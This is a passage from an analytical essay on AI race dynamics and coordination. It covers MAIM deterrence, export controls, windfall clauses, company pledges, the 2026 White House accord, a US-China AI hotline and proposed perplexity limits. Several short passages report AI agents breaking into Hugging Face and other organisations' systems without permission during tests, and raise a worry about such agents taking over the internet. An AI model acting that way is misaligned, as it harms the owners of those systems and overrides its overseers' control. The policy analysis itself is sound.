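*Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that MAIM's red lines are unclear and that states could not monitor them. AI can take over research gradually, so there may be no single day when people stop doing it. Delaney adds that the leader could advance in steps too small to provoke an attack. For instance, a country that increased its computing power by 10% a month would have about three times as much after a year.

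Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no country has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. A small act of sabotage early on can also show a state where its rival draws the line.

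The power grid is a comparatively easy case because everyone would notice if it failed. Two governments could look at the same AI project and honestly disagree about whether a recursion had begun. The victim of early sabotage might also take it for an ordinary attempt to slow a competitor, especially if the attacker kept developing its own AI.

Rivals may also have too little time to respond. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts give months or years, and that states could set an earlier red line if necessary. An earlier line would leave more time, but it would also cover more ordinary commercial research, so rivals would be less likely to accept it.

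### Dispersed and hardened data centers

A state could try to protect its AI from sabotage by building underground or by spreading training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and expensive. The largest data centers hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that they are hard to build underground. The supply chains for the best chips are also so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

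These obstacles may not last. Katzke and Futerman, who also expect large projects to be visible, acknowledge that better distributed training or more efficient algorithms could make such projects harder to detect. The obstacles also affect the two sides unequally. Mueller notes that the size and diversity of America's AI industry already make it hard to cripple. If only the leader can survive sabotage, the threat is no longer mutual, and the leader could use sabotage to protect its advantage.

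Protecting a project from only some kinds of attack could be worse than leaving it exposed. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if states secured their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone. In the earlier example, a state facing a 30% danger would choose the cyberattack, with an expected loss of about 17. If cyberattacks could not work, it would choose the missile strike, because the expected loss of 26 is still less than the 30 from waiting.

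MAIM also conflicts with efforts to stop theft. Delaney says that supporters of MAIM should oppose security level 5, the standard RAND designed to stop the most capable states, because it would make both spying and cyberattacks harder. But a spy who can see inside a project may also be able to steal its weights. If states tried to keep out criminals while leaving their projects open to leading powers, one of those powers could still copy the model and remove its safeguards.

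### Prevention is harder than retaliation

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to punish an attack after it happens. The victim knows that it has been attacked and usually by whom, and if the threat works, nobody has to carry it out. Under MAIM, a state has to act before any harm occurs, based on a guess about what its rival's project will become. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, therefore objects that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution that make nuclear deterrence work.

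Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but do not think it defeats their proposal, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation, and sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. That is a closer comparison than mutual assured destruction, but not a very reassuring one. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, so an attack on China or the United States would be far more dangerous.

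Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged it. Suppose success would be worth 100 to a state and a failed attempt −5, and rivals have a 90% chance of stopping the project. Trying is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 on average, which is more than the 0 the state would get by giving up. To deter it, rivals would need to threaten a further punishment or offer a shared form of restraint worth more than 5.5.

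Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. Sabotage would slow the state's project, protecting against sabotage would take money and time, and the state might choose a less dangerous way to develop AI. If the state fortified its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would also have better evidence of its intentions. These benefits are real but much smaller than the benefit of preventing the project altogether.

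The risk of escalation is harder to dismiss. If China sabotaged American AI, the United States could sabotage Chinese AI in return, but that threat might not deter China much. Mueller compares the exchange to a chess player giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen, which a state losing the race might welcome. The United States would therefore have to threaten something worse, and each side might keep escalating. If the sabotage were covert, the United States might also blame the wrong country. Russia, for example, may have more reason than China to attack American AI, since it has little chance of catching up by other means.

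Delaney has tried to estimate how likely MAIM is to work if the United States leads:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development substantially. The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Not every such confrontation would end in a major war, but a 17% chance of one is a large risk to accept for a 25% chance of slowing AI substantially. The estimates are personal judgments and not fully independent, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back.

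### Surviving an attack instead of inviting one

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) have since proposed almost the reverse of MAIM. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. They take the idea from the Cold War, when the superpowers became less tempted to strike first once each had weapons that could survive a strike.

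In the earlier example, suppose resilience cuts the cyberattack's chance of stopping the project from 50% to 10%, and the missile strike's from 75% to 25%. The level of danger above which the cyberattack is better than waiting then rises from 4% to about 17%. For the missile strike, that threshold rises from 25% to 50%.

The weakness of this strategy is that a project that can survive an attack can also keep racing. If the leader used this protection to race harder, and its rival came to put the danger of waiting at 60%, both kinds of attack would look worthwhile again. Submarines avoid this problem because they protect a country's ability to retaliate without letting it disarm its enemy, while a protected AI project might eventually do both.

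Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. This looks more promising than resilience alone, because restraint reduces the rival's fear while resilience makes an attack less useful. But it brings back the problem of how the leader can make a believable promise.

States would also have less reason to race or to attack if they believed that the loser of the race could still pull ahead later. RAND suggests this could happen if the losing country or company were better at withstanding and recovering from the disruption that AI causes.

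The nuclear situation has become less stable. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. A dispute between the two countries over AI sabotage would now take place without the treaty's limits.

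## Making caution affordable: a protected lead or shared gains

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. A government or company that wants more caution can therefore lengthen the lead, which gives the leader time to spare, or make defeat less painful, so that rivals try less hard to overtake. A policy can achieve one at the expense of the other. If it raises the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raises enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader's safety stays at 0.5.

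### Limits on chips and models

The United States protects its lead over China mainly with export controls, which restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Having fewer chips limits how many experiments a developer can run, how large a model it can train and how many customers it can serve. The last three American administrations have all used these controls, although the current one also lets Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China.

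Anthropic argues for tighter limits in *2028*, its May 2026 essay, which imagines two versions of that year. In the first, the United States has tightened the controls, and its best models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, it has not, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. To bring about the first, Anthropic wants the government to stop chip smuggling, tighten limits on chipmaking machines and their maintenance, and close a loophole that lets Chinese companies use American chips in data centers abroad. It also wants a law stating that unauthorized distillation is illegal. The chip controls and the distillation law support each other, because a developer needs chips to use the answers it has copied.

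Anthropic argues on safety grounds that a close race pushes companies to release models without prudent testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. A long lead would relieve both pressures.

Much of the appeal of export controls is that they do not require the United States to trust China. But China has to trust the United States not to use a long lead against it, and everyone has to trust American companies to devote some of that lead to safety.

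### Have the controls slowed China?

Chinese developers are short of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also reports that leading Chinese developers say the shortage is one of the main limits on their progress and blame the export controls for it. An executive at one large Chinese cloud company said a supply of the restricted chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect.

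Yet Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than this shortage would suggest. China has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. RAND cites a rate of progress that halves the compute needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, better methods would take almost two years to make up the difference. This estimate is crude, because national totals do not show how much compute any one developer uses for training, but it is far longer than the actual gap of about three months.

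Evasion explains part of the difference. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. According to the Financial Times, as cited by Anthropic, Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The controls do not prevent this because they cover the sale of chips, not remote use. Distillation and good engineering probably explain much of the rest.

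The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody can say by how many months, because we can't observe how those developers would have progressed if they could buy chips freely. The gap between open-weight and closed models has not clearly widened since October 2025. The main sources also have a commercial interest in the question, since Anthropic would benefit from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors and the Chinese executives would benefit from looser ones.

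Critics often object that the export controls push China to build its own chips. Anthropic replies that China's largest chip programs began years before the controls, and that its chipmakers still cannot make enough advanced chips or memory. The early start shows that China wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls may still have added urgency. The controls also give Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. If superintelligence is only a few years away, the benefit of delaying China now may outweigh the risk of a strong Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. If it is further off, the United States may lose its leverage before the time when that leverage is most needed.

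### Who spends the lead?

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. A country 18 months ahead could hold back every new model for a year and still be six months ahead. The favorable scenario in Anthropic's essay does not include such a delay. In it, American companies keep releasing much stronger models and their lead keeps growing, while democracies use the time to write rules, strengthen their cyber defenses and win allies. Those rules might slow development, but Anthropic does not ask American developers in the essay to give up any particular part of their lead.

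The companies that share a national lead are also racing one another. Suppose company A leads another American company, B, by 0.1, and a Chinese company, C, by 0.3. B's enmity toward A is 0.2 and C's is 0.9. To stop B from overtaking it, A must keep its safety at or below 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. To stop C, the limit is 0.3/0.9 = 0.33, so A chooses 0.33. If chip limits double A's lead over C, A's safety rises only to 0.5, because B now sets the lower limit. If B's enmity were 0.5, A would have to keep its safety at 0.2 to stop B, and the chip limits would make no difference.

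Anthropic's safety policy has the same limitation, because its promise to use a lead for safety no longer applies when any competitor, American or Chinese, is close. Export controls would therefore do more for safety if a domestic rule or agreement also slowed American competitors.

A longer lead may also make the rival more reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the dangerous laggard is one that could still win by cutting corners. If that is true of AI, extending a lead from three months to eight might increase the danger, while extending it to 24 might reduce it. Nobody knows where the dangerous range begins or ends. If the lead is very long, the rival may attack before the leader can finish, a danger Katzke and Futerman describe in *The Manhattan Trap*.

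### Cheaper chips for a chosen developer

A government could make compute cheap for a developer it favors instead of making it scarce for a rival. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study both kinds of price change in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance, which raises their chance of winning.

The effect of a price change for everyone depends on how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Suppose performance and safety both grow with the square root of the compute spent on them. A developer starts with odds of 4 to 1 against causing a disaster, a risk of 20%, and then doubles both budgets:

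| Effect of 1% more performance on the odds of safety | New odds | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers them by 0.5% | 4.8 to 1 | 17% |
| Lowers them by 1% | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| Lowers them by 2% | 2.8 to 1 | 26% |

Raising the price of compute for everyone would help in the last row, where cheap compute makes AI more dangerous, but would do harm in the first. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they grow, but that is far from enough to show which row describes a superintelligence.

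A large enough subsidy for a single developer can push the risk close to zero. Its rivals can no longer compete, so the favored developer spends its cheap compute on safety. A smaller subsidy can raise the risk, because the favored developer buys more performance while its rivals still have a chance. The result for large subsidies assumes that performance is valuable only for winning. A company that also earns more from a stronger model might keep buying performance after its rivals had given up.

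In Jensen and colleagues' model, subsidizing the more careful developer reliably helps only if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. Subsidizing a developer that is only slightly more careful often makes the outcome worse. If developers differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidize the less worried one. That developer stops racing so hard once it is comfortably ahead, while the more worried one would not cut safety much even when behind. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving many numerical examples and did not prove them in general. A government also seems unlikely to reward the more reckless company.

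Whoever pays has to trust the recipient, because a chip bought for safety research can just as easily be used to train a stronger model. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that offer cheaper compute in return for a promised level of safety. Cloud companies already give favored developers special terms, and the paper mentions Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, but they do this for commercial reasons rather than to reward caution.

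### Pledging the winner's profits

Lowering enmity means letting the losers benefit too. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, mainly to distribute wealth more fairly. Under the clause, AI developers promise in advance to give away a large part of any extremely large profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to Armstrong's model and found that it could also make the race safer.

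A company that loses the race minds less if the winner spends half its profits on causes they both value. The winner also has less to gain by coming first. The effect depends on what the companies think of the causes, which Bova and colleagues measure with a number *d*. At *d* = 0, a company values the donation as much as keeping the money, and at *d* = 1 it thinks the donation is as bad as a disaster. If the winner gives away a share τ of its profits, enmity falls from *e* to

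*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, so it chooses a safety of 0.25. Now suppose every company pledges half its windfall to causes with a *d* of 0.2. Enmity falls to 0.44 and the leader's safety rises to 0.45. Success is now worth 0.9 to the leader instead of 1, but it is much more likely, so the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41. The runner-up's rises from 0.05 to 0.225.

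If companies pledge everything, enmity falls to zero and the winner takes every precaution. Companies that do not yet know who will lead would still gain from such a pledge if they liked the causes well enough. With a μ of 2, these are the limits:

| Companies | Enmity | Chance of disaster without a clause | A full pledge pays if *d* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.67 |
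| 2 | 1 | 42% | 0.71 |

Companies gain more by signing when the race is more dangerous. In the second row, they would sign even if they would rather a rival kept the money than donated it, because the clause removes a 45% chance of losing everything.

A company that already knows it is ahead may also want to sign. Suppose it would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.4, and *d* is 0.3. If all the companies pledge 68% of the windfall, the leader can take every precaution and still win, and its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.8. Bova and colleagues consider such a clause credible because they find that companies would seldom want to abandon it after learning their positions.

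That covers the period before anyone wins. Once the winner has its profits, the danger has passed and it would be richer if it broke its promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might even be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. The losers would have to trust the winner, or a court that could still make it pay. The companies would also have to agree on which causes to fund and bring in every competitor. In the proposed design, the clause takes effect only if all of them sign, which protects each from being bound alone but lets any one company block the whole scheme.

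Money also does little to ease some kinds of enmity. A company that fears bankruptcy may accept a share of its rival's profits, but a government that fears domination probably won't.

No frontier developer appears to have adopted a full windfall clause. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that governments may need new economic models so that everyone can share in the value AI creates, but he does not promise any particular share of OpenAI's profits.

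### Technology in return for restraint

A leader could also compensate its rival with technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft named after the United Nations' nuclear agency, models two states that gain knowledge through random discoveries. Each discovery has ordinary economic value, but research sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. At some unknown point, a discovery leads to transformative AI, which gives its owner a lasting advantage and does lasting harm to the other state.

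Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one state is trying out new designs.

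Whether both sides accept can depend on the size of the gap. In one worked case, where losing costs four times as much as winning brings in, the results are:

| Leader's advantage in discoveries | Does the laggard accept? | Does the leader accept? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, it could still win | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | Yes | No, it will probably win anyway |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, which appears when ordinary advances are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching. If those advances are worth less, a laggard far enough behind either gives up or accepts a deal, but if they are worth too much, no deal works. Lower stakes do not always help. When the penalty for losing in the worked example falls from four to one, the laggard always accepts, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything.

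The Goldilocks effect is a problem for anyone who wants both a long lead and a deal. Anthropic says the prospects for productive talks with China are best when the United States has a large advantage. In the worked example, a larger advantage makes the laggard more willing to accept a deal but the leader less willing to offer one. Export controls could therefore bring China into negotiations and also remove the United States' reason to concede anything. Nobody knows how many months of AI progress correspond to a gap of two discoveries.

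Stafford and Trager also find that the deal can hold when one side cannot monitor the other. If the leader cannot see whether the laggard is secretly doing research, the laggard may still comply because research is expensive and an accident would reveal the violation. This works best when transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand over technology on a fixed schedule. But a leader that goes too long without a discovery may have nothing to hand over, and the laggard will think it is cheating. The draft examines these two problems separately, so it does not show that a deal would hold if neither state could monitor the other.

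A deal in which the leader pays the laggard cash to stop research can collapse, though it seems simpler than sharing technology. The laggard stops research and the leader does not share its discoveries, so the gap grows. Suppose the leader would stop paying at a gap of five, because the laggard could no longer catch up. The laggard, foreseeing this, would return to the race at four, while it still had a chance. The leader, expecting that, would have no reason to pay at four, and the same reasoning can apply to each smaller gap until no deal is possible. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race. In other cases, particularly when discoveries are slow, payments work and technology sharing does not.

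The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet draft, which would have banned them from getting such weapons and offered little in return. The final version promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Around 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them. However, one historian, Swango, denies that the United States meant the treaty as a trade, and some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

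AI would be harder than nuclear technology to divide into safe and dangerous parts. A country can run a power reactor without learning every step of building a bomb, but a model that writes good software may also write good cyberattacks. The laggard would also have to trust the leader with transformative AI. Stafford and Trager's game ends when someone builds it, so the game doesn't cover whether the leader would treat the laggard well afterward.

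The United States and China have no such bargain in 2026. American policy mostly withholds technology, and there is no sign that China promised to restrain its AI research in return for the chips it can now buy. Chinese developers give away the weights of strong models without asking anyone for restraint.

### Helping the leader instead of racing it

A trailing company could drop out and help the leader. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead of the second company and 0.5 ahead of the third, with an enmity of 0.8. The leader's safety is then only 0.125. If the second company stops competing, the leader's margin over its nearest competitor grows to 0.5 and its safety rises to 0.625. The second company's expected payoff rises from 0.025 to 0.125, even if it gets no share of the leader's success.

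OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would be settled case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would decide whether the other project was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and a company that hopes to win has reasons to decide that it isn't.

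The charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, but the promise no longer seems to guide the company. Euronews (2026) noted that the promise is missing from the principles Altman published in April. In them, he expects only "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further. He says OpenAI will be open about why its principles change, but he does not explain this omission. In June, OpenAI (2026) listed the new principles as the ones that guide its work.

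In October, Altman told his staff about three possible paths for AI, one of which was a full merger of the main AI companies. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported the talk. According to a Chinese account of that report, 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, he called the merger the "Demis plan", after an idea that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had about ten years ago. The companies would combine, or pool their results, in a body like CERN, the particle physics laboratory that many European countries run together, and it would supply new models to the countries taking part. Altman preferred the second path, an international regulator. He said the third path, in which one company uses its lead to "melt" everyone else's chips, was obviously bad. He also said that the first two needed large-scale coordination, and that OpenAI could not give way to its competitors for now.

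A merger requires more trust than any of the other schemes. Each company would have to trust its partners to share control and profits, and the public would have to trust a project with no close rival to check its conduct. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, defends commercial competition partly because it "helps prevent a concentration of power". A merger of American companies would end the race among them, but Chinese developers would remain outside it and the race between countries would continue.

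Competition law is another obstacle because it exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. In September, OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation. The companies' worries about antitrust law made many people suspect other motives. The suspicion is reasonable because an agreement to slow down for safety could also protect the three companies' profits.

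The companies' current plans are much more modest. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes plans to set up a joint standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early 2027. It would support independent evaluators inside each company and set rules for reporting safety incidents, but the three companies would continue to compete.

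## Company pledges and talks between governments

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, but no government would punish a member that ignored its rules. Most of the other promises that companies and governments made in 2026 about the pace of AI are also unenforceable.

### What a promise can do without a penalty

A company that breaks an unenforced promise pays no fine, but its promise can still affect what rivals do, because they can learn from it what the company intends. They learn more from a pledge that a careless company would be less willing to sign. In the stag hunt, a developer should be careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be too. Suppose A is 60% sure of B, and B then signs a pledge that any careful company would sign. If a careless company would also sign 80% of the time, because the pledge requires little, A's confidence rises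 only to 65%, and A still cuts corners. If the pledge instead obliges B to let outside evaluators into its offices, and a careless company would sign only 30% of the time, A's confidence rises to 83%, which is enough for A to be careful.

A public pledge also makes it easier for companies to justify slowing down together. A chief executive who delays a model alone has to explain to investors why a rival released first. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI company employees, because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". For an agreement to be common knowledge, each company must know that the others agree and that the others know it agrees. Without this knowledge, a company may expect to slow down alone even if the others privately agree.

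The third effect is on reputation. If customers or employees leave a company that breaks its word, their departure works like the penalty in the prisoner's dilemma, provided the company loses more from it than it gains by cheating. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one way this can happen in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He recalls asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice once a few recruits had done so. This is his account of his own company's influence, and even if it is right, losing a few recruits matters little compared with what a company might hope to gain from building superintelligence first.

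The first global AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and leading companies agreed to let governments test their models. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance.

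### From a staff letter to a White House accord

*Pacing the Frontier* came out on July 28, 2026, with 1,134 signatures, and later had 1,171. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

That made the letter easy to sign, so a signature is weak evidence that the signer would hold back when it mattered. The list of signatories is more informative, and includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google's head of AI safety, and Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. The people in charge of rival projects could therefore see that they shared a worry. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

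Amodei asked for a slowdown on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, without being asked to. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

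He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behavior that worries researchers. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and in October it agreed to an assessment by METR.

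Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed the essay on the day it appeared (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed it, according to Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*. None of the four gave up anything by doing so. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and Washington called the idea a hoax.

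On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that developers of frontier models should set up:

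1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment (whether it does what its developer intends) during training and use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and the company should make sure its models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
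4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop AI. They set no ceiling on capability and no minimum time for testing, so a company could satisfy all of them while training as fast as its chips allow. A strict board committee might delay a model until engineers fixed a flaw, but each company's own directors would make that decision.

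The accord created no legal duties either. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and left open the possibility of a later law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The vice president said that day that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

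### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington four days before the accord. They agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

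A hotline between governments can reduce the danger of war without slowing anyone's AI development. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, China might take this for deliberate sabotage and retaliate. With a hotline, American officials could quickly explain what had happened and help stop the intrusion. Such an incident is plausible, since Anthropic alone has reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission. But the hotline works only if Chinese officials believe the explanation, and a government that had ordered an attack would give the same one.

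Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Beijing made no immediate comment on the White House's account of the deal.

The United States has also ruled out a stronger agreement. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his country rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A dialogue between two governments fits that position because it creates no body that could inspect or overrule either of them, but it is much less than the employees had asked for in July.

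The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November, when Trump and Xi also planned to meet at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Public records don't seem to show whether the AI exchange took place or what it produced. In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei praised the September hotline and mentioned no later result.

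### A ceiling on capability

The most specific proposal for a limit came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On November 22, he called for "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until people were better able to understand and monitor AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). To monitor models, developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but Pachocki expects this method to keep getting less reliable. He gave finding a replacement for it as an example of a milestone that would lift the first limit.

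Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities and to put safeguards in place before each increase. Their proposal resembles Fudenberg and Koh's safety line, which firms may follow but not overtake.

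A limit has to be measurable, and Pachocki suggests using perplexity along with other measurements. A language model reads text in tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Because the average is geometric, very low probabilities count heavily. At a perplexity of 2, the model is about as uncertain as a person guessing a coin toss.

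OpenAI measures this after the first stage of training, on internal code that the model has never seen, and reports the logarithm. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the first two values below. The third is Pachocki's own forecast, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. The other columns assume natural logarithms, the usual choice:

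| Stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| Models begin to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of this kind. If so, developers could use perplexity to tell when a model is likely to have such abilities, before anyone knows what they are or how to test for them. But the steps are small, so even a small measurement error matters a great deal.

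Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which is a large source of error. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss (log-perplexity times the number of tokens) of 152. The model that splits the passage into 200 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.76. The one that splits it into 220 has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone, though it is no better at prediction.

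Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on December 4. He published Anthropic's own results, but noted that nobody can compare the companies' scores because each company tests its models on its own code. He also objected that a limit on perplexity would encourage companies to improve their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, so a company that had reached the limit could continue with reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same log-perplexity, about 0.904, but because their later training differed, they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

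The problems of comparison look fixable. Companies could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and an independent body could test every model on the same secret text. Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is harder to answer with any version of perplexity. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover the later stages of training, which would require most of the ordinary capability tests that perplexity was supposed to improve on.

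OpenAI's two essays also don't name an outside body to check the scores. Schelling thought rivals could keep to a limit if each could see the other observing it, as with a halt to nuclear tests. Companies can't check each other's scores this way, because each calculates its score on its own private code, though Kaplan's reply does call for evaluators inside the companies.

### Whose interests, and who is left out

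Amodei's critics suspect that pacing protects the companies already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when he made them. For example, Anthropic wants the government to require testing and audits that the company already carries out. Karpf would rather the industry had no say in its own rules. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has suggested that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

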